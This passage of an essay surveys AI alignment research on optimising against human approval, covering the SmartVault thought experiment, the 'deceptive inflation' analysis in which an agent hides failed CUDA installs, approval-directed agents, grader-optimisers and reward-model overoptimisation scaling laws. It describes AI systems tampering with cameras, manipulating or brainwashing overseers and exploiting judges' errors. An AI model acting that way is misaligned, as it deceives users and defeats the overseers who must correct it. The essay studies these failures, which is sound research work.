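Yudkowsky's comment makes a stronger claim, that a sufficiently powerful search is almost certain to exploit its judge. He imagines an AI that writes one sentence at a time and a human operator who rates each sentence from 1 to 100. To isolate the problem, he assumes that the AI cares only about the next rating and can't seize the rating button. He still expects it to learn to "break the operator".

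Yudkowsky's reason is evolutionary. Our ancestors tried to persuade one another of things that suited the persuader, while listeners benefited from telling good arguments from bad. He expects that this produced a balance, in which people can resist roughly as much manipulation as other people can produce. That history did not prepare them for a persuader who searches much harder for persuasive arguments. He adds that such an AI would be useful only if its sentences earned higher ratings than a human's, and that this alone implies it searches harder than a human does for sentences that rate highly.

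Resistance to manipulation plausibly has a limit, but the argument's last step is weaker. A calculator's answers would earn higher ratings than a person's mental arithmetic without manipulating anyone. Higher ratings can come from better sentences, more effective manipulation or both, and the argument does not establish how much each contributes or how hard a search would have to be before judgement fails. People also have protections that their distant ancestors lacked, such as reference books and second opinions, although a contractor with a few seconds for each comparison can hardly use them.

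Whether an AI exploits errors in human judgement also depends on what people have to judge. William_S, another commenter, would not expect exploitation if the AI wrote single steps of a mathematical proof and the operator checked each step without seeing the earlier ones. Proofs of harder theorems can have more steps without having harder steps, so checking each one need not become harder. Medical advice is more difficult to divide in this way. Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's argument, but hoped that debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments.

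### The SmartVault

Someone can also reason without error and still endorse a disaster. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond using many sensors and machines. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict those judgements. The AI then searches many action sequences and carries out the one with the most favourable predicted judgement. People could follow a few of the simplest sequences, but most are far too complicated, so they judge the video alone.

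Some of the sequences that lead to a video of a safe diamond involve replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. If the AI chooses one of these, the diamond is gone, even though the AI accurately predicted both the video and the human's judgement, and that judgement was a reasonable response to the video.

If a real defence and a fake one always produced the same video, the search would not favour either. It favours tampering when tampering produces the right picture more reliably. Suppose the best real defence keeps the diamond in view 95% of the time, while playing a recording to the camera shows a diamond 99.9% of the time. The search will choose the recording. The advantage of faking grows as the diamond becomes harder to protect.

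More cameras would help, because the AI would have to falsify what all of them show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu recommend this as a precaution but don't want to rely on it. Extra cameras might fail against a system that can make complex enough plans, and they think it is dangerous to depend on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. Sending someone to look would not solve the problem in the worst case, since the AI could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

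However, the video model does have the information people need, because it must represent the tampering in some way to predict the picture afterwards. Developers could therefore train it to answer questions in situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it remains honest where they are not. But a model could also pass this training by always giving the answer that a person watching the video would give. If the tampering were undetectable, that model would report that the diamond was safe. When the essay appeared, nobody had found a training method that reliably ruled this out.

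The essay describes the SmartVault as a simplified caricature and looks for any situation, however unlikely, in which a training strategy fails. The case shows that accurate predictors and sensible judges are not enough, but it does not show how often real systems would fail this way. A mild version of this failure has occurred in practice. Charlie Steiner recalls in *Goodhart: Endgame* that people who tried to train a simulated robot to pick up a ball approved when it merely put its hand between the ball and the camera.

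### What happens when the judge sees only part

The vault's owner suffers from partial observability: the judge sees only part of what happened, and different events can look the same. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF does under this condition. Their judge knows that the view is incomplete. On seeing an observation, such as a log file, the judge assigns a probability to each course of events that might lie behind it and rates the observation by the average:

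apparent value = sum, over possible events, of (judge's probability of the event × its true value)

Standard RLHF assumes that the judge saw everything. Even with unlimited ratings, it would therefore learn apparent value and train the system to maximise that. An overestimation error is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and an underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues average each error over everything a system does, then compare the trained system with the one that has the highest true value. They define two failures:

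- Deceptive inflation: the trained system has a larger average overestimation error than the best system, and a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification: the trained system has a smaller average underestimation error than the best system, and a lower true value.

Deceptive inflation makes work look better than it is, while overjustification sacrifices real value to show that the work was good. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, when fifteen minutes would do, and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

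They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the trained system does not have the highest true value and the best system does not have the highest apparent value. The theorem assumes that each event always produces the same observation. The proof uses the fact that apparent value minus true value equals overestimation error minus underestimation error. The trained system has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best system, so this difference is larger for the trained system. It must therefore have more overestimation error, less underestimation error or both.

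In one of their examples, an agent installs software, including a toolkit called CUDA, while the judge sees only a log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with an instruction that suppresses error messages. A successful installation looks the same in the log either way. Suppose, for illustration, that installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, skipping is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the agent hid a failure and a two-in-three chance that it skipped the step. Such a log therefore has an apparent value of −2.

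| What the agent does | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −2 |
| Installs it and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 2 | 4 |

RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors because that looks best to the judge, even though showing them is best. The judge overrates each hidden failure by 4, and half the attempts fail, so the average overestimation error is 2. This behaviour, called deceptive inflation, depends on the judge being fairly trusting. With these numbers, the agent stops benefiting from hiding errors once the judge believes that more than two-thirds of silent logs come from failed attempts. Lang and colleagues trained agents on their own version of the example, using a simulated judge, and the behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

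Greater suspicion can cause the opposite failure. In another of the paper's examples, the agent installs NumPy, a programming library, and the ordinary log is silent when installation succeeds. Suppose that installation always works and is worth 10, or 9 if the agent also produces a long log that the user would rather not see. A judge who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean success or a skipped step values it at 5, so the agent produces the long log, which is overjustification. If the judge instead believes that 95% of silent logs mean success, the judge values a silent log at 9.5, and the agent has no reason to install NumPy because skipping the step also leaves the log silent.

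In both examples, the judge's beliefs stay the same whatever the agent learns to do. Once the agent always hides errors, every log that omits CUDA hides a failure, yet the judge still considers a skipped step twice as likely as a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value would agree on average if the judge knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly. They call these conditions unrealistic. But judges who discovered a few hidden failures would presumably become more suspicious, and their new ratings would then weaken the incentive to hide errors.

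A developer who knew the judge's beliefs could instead try to correct for them. In four small tests with a simulated judge, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a corrected version found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Correction can fail because the ratings do not contain enough information. Since a successful CUDA installation looks the same with or without error suppression, the developer cannot learn from any number of ratings how much the user minds the suppression when the installation succeeds.

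The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it gives no lower limit on the harm. It is more useful for classifying failures than for showing that they are common. It also requires no intent, so an agent can count as deceptive without any concept of the judge's beliefs. The judge in the model weighs possibilities more consistently than real people do, so the model is optimistic in that respect. It also leaves out systems that report on their own work, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the value is rising. A chatbot answering a question about a medical treatment similarly describes evidence that the patient hasn't seen.

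### Does approval also teach good conduct?

These arguments apply to systems that maximise approval, but Tyre doubts that training on approval would produce one. In the dialogue with Wentworth, he argues that raters mostly approve of good conduct, so training rewards a mixture of doing what looks good and doing what is good. A system might learn that hurting people is bad long before it could model raters' behaviour in detail, and it might retain that lesson. Tyre also asks why slightly wrong ratings should lead to catastrophe.

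Wentworth agrees that small errors everywhere would be tolerable, but he worries about corner cases where ratings are wildly wrong. Although he expects an AI to learn roughly what people mean by happiness, he doubts that this concept would guide its behaviour, because pursuing ratings earns more reward whenever ratings and good conduct differ during training. Training therefore favours pursuing ratings.

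Tyre replied that raters would severely punish anything as blatant as taking control of them. Wentworth answered with a hypothetical AI that, during training, has the chance to force simulated people to press an approval button. It refrains because the real raters watching would disapprove. After its release, it has the chance to force the real raters to press the button, which would guarantee good ratings. The same goal produces good behaviour in training and terrible behaviour afterwards, without any long-term plan to deceive. Tyre found the argument reasonable as a guess about superintelligent systems, but remained unsure.

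Wentworth's argument works best for an AI that plans towards a single goal. Tyre thought that GPT-4 was probably closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. RLHF could teach such a system good answers to questions that raters judge well and bad answers to those they judge badly, without making the whole system aim to please raters. Its behaviour in unfamiliar situations would depend on which of these habits carried over, and neither side's reasoning shows which ones would.

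Tyre's objection is much weaker against best-of-n, which picks the draft with the highest predicted score, regardless of what the language model has learned. A model with good habits might rarely write exploitative drafts, but the selection step would still favour any that scored highly. Wentworth points out that Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens if a system optimises hard for human ratings. Tyre's objection makes it less certain that training produces such a system, but gives no reason to think such a system would be safer.

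Tyre and Wentworth agree that raters who knew everything would largely remove the problem. Tyre suggests it might be enough for raters to know everything the AI knows, and a solution to the SmartVault problem would give them that knowledge. Wentworth cautiously replies that this might be enough.

### Whether there are true values to miss

A different objection is that endorsement can't fall short of people's true values if they have no single set of them. Steiner argues for this view in *Reducing Goodhart*, the series that *Goodhart: Endgame* concludes. Humans are physical systems, and to say what someone wants, an observer has to choose a way of modelling that person. Several models may fit the same behaviour equally well but imply different things about unfamiliar situations. In Steiner's view, even complete knowledge of a person's brain might not single out one model as correct.

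If so, the quality term in the equation score = quality + error has no unique value. Steiner still treats Goodhart's law as a problem, but he reinterprets the theoretical arguments as showing how different models of a person's values diverge under optimisation. An output that one reasonable model ranks highest may be terrible according to another. He still considers an AI to be behaving badly if it interprets people in ways that they would reject, settles conflicts between interpretations in ways that they dislike, or pushes the world into a state where talk of human preferences no longer makes sense.

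Many of the cases above don't depend on true values. The vault's owner believes the diamond is there, but it isn't. The woman with the painful knee would refuse the injection if she knew about the drug interaction. Steiner accepts that the usual picture, in which people have true values and a proxy fails to capture them, works well when people are simply wrong about what they will get.

His objection matters more when reflection could reasonably lead to different conclusions. Suppose the injection is safe in the short term and gives comfort now, but causes stiffness at seventy. The woman might refuse it after an hour with a pharmacist and accept it after an hour with a friend who had the same treatment, without making a factual mistake either time. Her considered endorsement then depends on how she reflects, so there may be no single answer to how far her quick approval departs from it.

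Steiner therefore recommends caution about pushing the world into conditions where models of human preferences disagree. He expects the notion of what people prefer to break down there, not an indescribable paradise. A commenter replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. Avoiding unfamiliar outcomes could then mean giving up some of the benefits people wanted from a powerful search.

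## The dispute over whether approval-directed agents avoid the failure

One proposal keeps the powerful search but changes what the AI searches for. Paul Christiano (2014), in *Approval directed agents*, describes an AI called Arthur and a man called Hugh who oversees it. Arthur does not look for the outcome that people would like best. Before each action it does two things:

1. It estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length.
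2. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Arthur predicts what Hugh would say, so Hugh seldom has to rate anything. The imagined Hugh can therefore spend hours on a choice that the real Hugh would make in seconds, and can have assistants, fast computers and the benefit of hindsight. For the painful knee, Arthur would give the answer that Hugh would approve of after an hour with the leaflet and the pharmacist. But in practice, Arthur's predictor will usually have far more hurried judgements than considered ones to learn from.

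The trade-off is that an approval-directed agent may make weaker decisions. At chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which are not always the moves that win. Christiano says that Arthur's decisions can be no better than the ability of the less capable of the two allows. He hopes to loosen this limit by having Hugh judge smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next, so that the whole program could play better than Hugh.

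Even a wise Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give 0 to crossing when the bridge collapses and 0.995 to an unnecessary detour, the detour has the higher expected rating, and Arthur takes it.

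### Why Christiano expects it to fail gracefully

If developers give a machine a slightly wrong goal, the machine may work against them and have a reason to hide it. Christiano expects mistakes about approval to cause milder trouble. If Hugh, the human overseer, were apathetic and only glanced at each proposal, Christiano thinks Arthur, the AI agent, would do careless work. He thinks Hugh would soon notice, unless Hugh had deliberately approved of actions that concealed the problem. If Arthur were cleverer than Hugh expected, it would merely be unable to use all of its intelligence.

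In *Act based agents*, Christiano pictures the possible interpretations of human wishes as a landscape, with the right one inside a massive crater of interpretations that are good enough. He argues that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that Hugh would not approve of an action that killed him. An AI anywhere in the crater would also ask Hugh what to do and not manipulate him, and his answers would gradually lead it towards the right interpretation.

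This argument is good for actions that look terrible when someone describes them, but weaker for actions that look good and aren't, which a maximiser tends to pick. Hugh is unlikely to be equally careless about everything. If he skims, he will probably favour confident answers, and Arthur will supply them. Hugh may not notice for a long time, just as the judge in the CUDA example never saw the hidden failures.

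Christiano himself mentions an exception, in which Hugh accidentally specifies a different overseer whose aims conflict with Hugh's. That overseer would have a reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find the mistake and fix it. Christiano considers this unlikely, since a botched description of Hugh will probably not describe another intelligent mind.

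### Four replies to the worry about maximisation

Arthur still takes the action with the highest predicted rating, so misunderstandings, manipulation and attacks on the overseer's computer could all affect its choices. *In defense of maximization* gives four reasons to worry less.

Hugh approves of actions rather than outcomes. An AI that searched over outcomes might choose any strange state of the world that technically fitted its instructions, but Arthur can carry out a scheme of many steps only if Hugh would approve of each one. MONA, a training method that researchers have since tested, applies a similar idea. How much this requirement rules out depends on what counts as one action. The wiki contributor IssaRice observes in *Possibility of act-based agents* that Christiano sometimes treats something as large as helping Hugh stay in control as a single action. For a chatbot, an action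 might be a whole reply, in which case a judge who misreads the answer about the knee has misjudged the action itself. If actions are very small, though, someone might separately approve of buying a video recorder, connecting it to the vault's camera and testing the playback, without ever considering the three together.

Other AI systems, about as capable as Arthur, could help Hugh judge. They could point out misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, or two agents with rival proposals could argue in front of him, as in the experiments on debate. This should help with any error that Hugh would recognise once someone pointed it out. For example, a rival agent would have a strong incentive to mention that the injection is dangerous alongside the woman's other drug. Debate would help less if both agents had learned from the same ratings and neither had learned to mention drug interactions,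 or if Hugh could not tell which agent was right. The helpers would also be seeking Hugh's approval, so he would need some reason to think they could win it more easily by exposing real errors than by inventing them.

Slightly weaker AI systems could look for faults in the approval process before Arthur uses it. Christiano intends this for problems that Hugh could not fix afterwards, such as a proposal that takes over his computer as soon as he opens it. Weaker systems are probably safer to rely on, but they may miss an attack that only a stronger one could devise. Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, describes a similar difficulty with penalising an AI for tampering with its reward. Developers would have to list every form of tampering in advance, and the list would not change as the AI got cleverer. The vetting systems would therefore have to stay close to Arthur in ability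 at every stage, and nobody knows how small the gap would need to be.

Christiano's last and most ambitious reply is that Arthur's internal steps could be approval-directed too. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide which calculations to do and which ideas to pursue, and it could base each decision on what Hugh would approve of. Hugh would not approve of a step such as "look for proposals that Hugh will misread", so Arthur would not take it, even if it led to a higher rating. Such an agent would do whatever a series of approved steps led to, instead of maximising approval overall, and Christiano thinks that Hugh might prefer the result.

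An approval-directed agent cannot check every step for approval, because working out whether Hugh, the overseer, would approve of a step itself takes steps. If each check took ten smaller steps, and each of those needed its own check, the sixth layer would contain a million steps and would still need a seventh. Christiano accepts that some steps must happen without a check, as when a program moves data between two registers because that is the next instruction. He replies that the process can end in routines weaker than Hugh, which would be poor at finding clever ways to exploit him.

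That reply suits a program that people assemble from parts they understand better than it suits a large neural network. A network's lowest-level operations are multiplications and additions, which are weaker than Hugh, but nobody chose them one at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and any skill at exploiting people would come from how they combine. There may be no intermediate steps between a single multiplication and the finished answer that Hugh could read and judge. Christiano originally doubted that developers could get an approval-directed agent by searching over possible agents and testing their behaviour, which is roughly how they now train networks. He later withdrew that conclusion and made the problem a research priority.

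The reply also assumes that Hugh is coherent, so that steps he likes add up to behaviour he likes. Christiano notes that an agent made of approved parts might make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and calls this an advantage because the agent can then be more capable than its overseer. But then Hugh's approval of the parts no longer guarantees his approval of the whole. The agent would also still choose its thoughts by a score, Hugh's predicted approval, and a harmful step could score well. For example, "find the considerations that would most change Hugh's mind" sounds like good practice, but could begin a search for manipulative arguments. Hugh may well judge small steps more reliably than finished plans. If so, internal approval would reduce the problem without removing it.

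IssaRice's notes record a further doubt about the predictor. To predict what a person will do, a system may have to model someone who pursues goals, and some critics fear that goal-seeking processes inside the predictor could eventually overpower the approval-directed part.

Christiano is tentative about his conclusions. In *In defense of maximization* he calls his safeguards "plausibly sufficient" and says he knows of no credible concrete scenario in which the maximising does special harm. He adds that he would still be more comfortable with a system that did not use its ingenuity to exploit its users. In *Approval directed agents* he guesses that whether an intelligent agent can be built without goal-directed behaviour inside it will depend on "how AI plays out".

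### Changing the overseer and fooling him

Demski describes more exactly what approval-direction prevents. Some AI systems predict the reward they will receive and act to maximise it. If a program calculates the reward, such a system gains by altering the program. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, which means getting reward by interfering with whatever supplies it. The solution is to score each plan with the current program. A plan to rewrite the program then scores badly, because it achieves nothing by the current program's standard.

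The hard problem arises when the program measures how much a human likes the results. The AI no longer gains by rewriting the program, but it can gain by manipulating the human. Approval-directed agents apply the same solution again by having the human's current self judge the plan. If the human is Hugh, he would now rate a plan to brainwash him very low, even if he would be delighted after being brainwashed.

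The table compares how three designs would score three plans. The last plan has a serious flaw that Hugh would never spot.

| What the agent maximises | Rewrite the scoring program | Brainwash Hugh | Flawed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score the program will show later | High | High | High |
| Hugh's later satisfaction, as today's program measures it | Low | High | High |
| Today's Hugh's rating of the plan | Low | Low | High |

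The final column does not change, because the flawed plan works on Hugh as he already is. Letting today's Hugh judge removes the reward for changing him but not the reward for finding his existing mistakes. The low rating for brainwashing also depends on the plan being described frankly. Hugh might approve of the same plan if it were described to him as "a long conversation with Hugh about new evidence".

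In practice a learned model stands in for Hugh, and Demski asks how anyone could trust it. His example is a system that learns from labelled examples what it means to build a bridge. The system could learn the intended idea or "whatever the people who prepared these examples labelled as bridge-building". The second idea always fits the examples at least as well. If the labellers made one mistake in a thousand examples, the intended idea fits 999 of them and the second fits all 1,000. More examples do not help, because any label people give them will also fit the second idea.

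A model of Hugh's approval could likewise predict either what Hugh would think on reflection or what he would enter on the form. Demski suggests asking people about hypothetical cases in which the two ideas differ, such as a world where bridges exist but nobody is there to label them. This would require the AI to explain its ideas in terms people understand, which he considers a large problem in its own right.

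### Endorsing an answer and endorsing the search

Elsewhere, Demski gives a definition of endorsement that helps to explain why Hugh's approval of the flawed plan is worth so little. Up to this point, endorsement has meant a favourable judgement of an output. Demski defines it as an attitude towards a source. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs about some claim X if, on learning Bob's probability for X, she would adopt it as her own:

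P_Alice(X, given that Bob's probability for X is p) = p

In his example, a coin lands where only Bob can see it. Alice thinks heads and tails are equally likely, but if she learned that Bob was 99% sure of heads, she would be 99% sure too. She endorses Bob's belief because she knows it depends on how the coin landed. If she knew Bob would announce heads whatever he saw, his announcement would leave her at 50%.

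The judge who rates one bad answer in every thousand above all the sound ones approves of such an answer when she sees it, but she would not endorse the process that found it if she knew about her weakness. If someone asked her beforehand whether she would accept whichever of 1,000 drafts a search predicts she will like best, she would work out that the search has a 63% chance of returning one of these bad answers, and she would refuse.

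Demski extends the definition to choices. Alice endorses Bob's choice as serving a goal if she would choose the same when she had that goal herself and knew what he chose. The woman with the painful knee might endorse a maximiser's choice as the answer she would rate highest, but not as the best advice for her knee. An approval-directed agent is safe to rely on only if Hugh could endorse its choices as serving what he wants. Christiano's proposal for approving internal steps is an attempt at something close to this, because Hugh is asked about the search as well as the result.

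Hugh can be wrong about processes too. Demski distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy, the quality people care about in a way of reasoning or of changing someone's mind. A child may resent compulsory mathematics homework and later be glad of it, and people on some drugs approve of what the drugs do to their judgement. He suspects that developers can only align an AI to some form of endorsement and hope that this form comes close enough to legitimacy.

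### Turner's two children

Alex Turner thinks developers should abandon approval as an aim rather than try to secure it. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), he considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. He criticises grader-optimisers, agents whose main aim is to get high marks from the grader.

He imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She has two unrealistic remedies: she can make him value hard work, or make him value whatever his model of her would evaluate as hard work. At first, both versions of the boy study. Then the second one notices that his model of her rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym, because she has a crush on the gym teacher. Much later, when he is far cleverer than she is, he discovers that writing a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head makes the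 model return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who values hard work has no reason to look for plans that the model overrates.

Neither discovery involves changing the mother, so letting today's overseer judge would not help. Turner says he is describing an agent that optimises a grader's output, and that tampering with the grader is a separate failure. He also denies that the problem is just an inexact goal. Of two people fanatical about diamonds, one might prefer pink and the other white. He expects that either would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that a superintelligent AI aiming at high evaluations of diamond production would make none.

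Turner applies this directly to Christiano's proposal. He grants that there are far fewer single actions than plans, and expects little trouble if the agent has only a few actions to choose from. But if an action can be a three-paragraph description in English, he thinks a clever agent will find descriptions that fool its overseer. Even with only ten plausible choices for each of 300 words, there are 10^300 possible texts. His personal estimates, which he does not derive from data, are about 95% confidence that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

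Turner allows an exception for a grader that gives full marks to a short, fixed list of plans and zero to everything else. An agent cannot fool such a grader, but the developers must already know the right plans. He also accepts that the boy who values hard work can make terrible mistakes. A correspondent suggested that the boy might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. Turner agreed that this could happen, but replied that the boy would want to avoid such errors, whereas the grader-optimiser searches for them.

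The parable shows that the two aims differ, and that the difference grows as the search becomes more powerful. It does not show how powerful the search must be before the difference matters. The boy could stumble on the connection with the gym teacher after a few dozen plans, but might need an astronomical number to find the blackboard trick. Arthur could be useful for a long time between those two points, if the small distortions are tolerable and someone limits the search.

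### Selection pressure in another form

In a reply to Turner's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says he thinks Turner has correctly described how one class of designs goes wrong, but asks what the alternative is and why it would be safer. He argues that any AI that achieves difficult things must act on plans that some process has selected very strongly, and that if the selection is slightly off target, the outcomes will be bad, whether the process is a grader or a set of values.

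Instead of a boy who values hard work, the mother might get one who values doing difficult things, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse grades. Shah gives a similar example with diamonds. During training, the AI tries a plan that produces pictures of diamonds, and its trainers teach it to value pictures by rewarding it because they think the diamonds are real. Or they reward it for wanting pretty, transparent rocks, and it eventually fills the universe with quartz. In both cases the AI pursues its own values and never tries to fool anyone, but the trainers' mistake still does damage.

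Turner pointed out that real agents consider only a few plans at a time. Shah replied that this does not by itself make them safe, since someone still has to explain where those plans came from. If a strong process generated them, it could have selected for the wrong thing, and if a weak one did, the AI is probably not very capable.

Turner answered that Shah was treating a nearly hopeless design and a merely difficult one as equivalent. An AI that truly values diamonds would produce them, but an actor that wants high marks from a grader would not, even if the grader truly cares about diamonds. He added that values need not be exact. People love their mothers for years while their other values shift, and an AI that lost one of several habits of favouring diamonds would stop favouring them in certain situations, without turning the universe into something else. Shah thought this missed the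 dangerous case, where the AI has a complete but mistaken value and pursues it with all its intelligence. He also argued that a grader need not be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent cannot exploit its errors, and that it could examine the agent's reasoning and training history as well as the finished plan.

They also discussed when the judges' errors matter. Trainers who instil values have to judge well during training, while a grader has to withstand everything the agent thinks of for as long as the agent operates, including after it becomes cleverer. This seems to favour Turner. Shah replied that an AI with good values is not obviously safe as it grows cleverer either, just as people would not obviously be safe if they could edit their own brains. The AI would need to reflect on its values and avoid changes that might damage them, and a good grader could require the same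 precautions.

Turner's distinction still holds. Other things being equal, a system that searches for its judge's errors is worse than one that merely inherits some of them. But they may not be equal, because developers can instil values only by rewarding behaviour that looks right to them. If raters reward reassuring medical advice, a model could learn to value patients' peace of mind above their health, and it would recommend the injection without caring about its ratings. Which design does more harm depends on how many errors people make while training it and how hard it later searches, and neither Turner nor Shah had measurements of either.

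### If trained models do not maximise reward

Turner and Shah both doubt that training with human feedback will usually produce systems that aim at approval, which affects how far the argument applies to present systems. Shah expects most AI systems of the near and medium term to have direct goals, even if their developers train them with human feedback and debate. Turner thinks such training will not produce grader-optimisers, and is glad of it. In his account, reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded output, so a model can acquire many habits that earned reward without aiming to earn more. Christiano similarly pointed out in 2014 that agents that maximised approval in tests need not do so in general, just as evolution selected people for reproductive success without making them reliable maximisers of it.

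If this is right, a model trained by RLHF is not an approval-directed agent, and neither Turner's objection to such agents nor Christiano's assurances about them apply to it. Christiano expected Arthur to cope with an unforeseen situation by predicting what Hugh would approve of, but a model with a set of learned habits might not make that prediction.

Training would therefore also mostly reinforce the errors in human judgement that the model happens to run into. Suppose that a corner case turns up once in a million drafts and that training samples 100,000. Unless training on similar answers makes it more common, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears and so is never rewarded. A system that aimed at approval and understood its judge could work out the same corner case without ever having produced it. But if raters make a common error, such as regularly favouring flattery, the model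 will meet thousands of rewarded examples and learn to flatter without aiming to please anyone.

Turner claims that a trained agent does not necessarily optimise for reward. Like Tyre's similar argument, this gives no reason to think that best-of-n avoids the failure. It also does not rule out grader-optimisers, because some training could still produce an agent that optimises for reward, perhaps because thinking about the rater earned more reward than any simpler habit.

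### Byrnes's argument from pride

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, tries to defend Christiano's idea without relying on the methods Christiano proposed for implementing it. Those methods, called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), train a series of AI systems, each with help from the one before. Byrnes does not believe they could produce very powerful AI, but he thinks human pride already works like an approval-directed agent.

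Byrnes describes a man who takes pride in his honesty because he greatly admires someone who prizes it, whom Byrnes calls Hugh after Christiano's overseer. The man would love to have Hugh's approval, and he may be sure he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But the plan repels him as soon as he considers it, because he imagines Hugh being appalled by it now. Hugh's delight after a successful trick would come too late to change that reaction. The imagined Hugh thus plays the role that Demski gave to the present overseer, and does so inside a mind capable of general intelligence. Byrnes attributes the man's reaction to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which is his own hypothesis about the brain.

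The example is evidence that a general intelligence can have this structure, which is more than the earlier arguments offered. It isn't evidence that the structure is reliable, and Byrnes concedes that the man might go ahead with the trick if other considerations outweighed his pride. People can also mislead the admirer they imagine. Turner describes how someone who wants a golden laptop might frame the purchase as a way to stimulate the economy and so help others, which makes it appeal to their altruism. A proud man could similarly persuade himself, and his imagined Hugh, that a convenient lie was really tact. The plan would then pass by exploiting an error in the evaluator, which is the failure that approval-direction was meant to avoid.

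A commenter under Byrnes's essay objected that nothing corrects an imagined judge who drifts away from what is good. The commenter also doubted that imagined approval is the main motive of people who work on philosophy or long-term strategy, since most of them seem to want the approval of living colleagues. Byrnes replied that if a few people sometimes act for imagined approval when they are confident that nobody will find out, then brains can do it, and engineers might learn from how they do it. He said he was not proposing to copy pride into machines, just as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like a bird.

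Byrnes discusses two unsolved problems from Demski's essay and says he does not know how to solve them. One is how to trust the learned overseer. A person considers several plans a second, and Byrnes estimates that a useful amount of AI labour would need billions or trillions of evaluations. If a thousand reviewers each examined one plan a day for a year, they would check 365,000, or less than 0.04% of a billion. The learned overseer would judge the rest alone, and a random check of that size would probably miss an error that affects one plan in ten million.

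The other problem is how Hugh could judge a plan that he does not understand. Byrnes imagines an AI that is trying to invent advanced nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up to mean nothing to the overseer. The AI cannot do the work if the imagined Hugh rejects whatever he cannot follow, and it learns to sound impressive if he approves ideas for sounding impressive. Another commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated human could follow well enough to rerun the experiments, since even a strange new concept must build on more familiar ones. That might work where an experiment can test the idea, as long as the overseer has time to learn the intermediate concepts.

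Christiano answers in *Act based agents* that the overseer need only be close to the AI in ability. He thinks it would be acceptable for a person, helped by other AI systems, to take a few days over a decision that the AI makes in a few seconds. He means this arrangement to last at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it is today.

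## Experiments with simulated judges

Turner and Shah lacked measurements of how hard a system must search before its judge's mistakes matter. These are expensive to make with people, because the effects are often small and researchers need many ratings to detect them, with a fresh set at every level of optimisation pressure. They therefore usually replace the person with a large, fixed model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the truth. The gold model rates pairs of answers, a smaller predictor learns from those ratings, and a system searches for answers that the predictor scores highly. The researchers then score the results with the gold model. This takes only computing time, so they can do it for any output.

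### The rise and fall of the gold score

The founding study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published in 2022. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained predictors with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each predictor, by best-of-n sampling and, separately, by reinforcement learning.

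With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the predicted score went on rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the starting model. The average gain in gold score then follows one of two curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α mainly sets how fast quality rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the predictor's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which selection reaches answers unlike those the predictor learned from. They found both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fit best, and the one for reinforcement learning can't hold for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using only results for up to 1,000 drafts, a KL divergence of about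 6, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts, a divergence of about 10.

Larger predictors withstood more pressure. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the predictor's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size and only β changed. More comparisons also helped, but predictors of every size did little better than guessing until they had about 2,000. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the predictors, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

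A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, since it wrote better answers to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its predicted and gold scores was about the same. These results are weak evidence about much larger models because they compare only two sizes.

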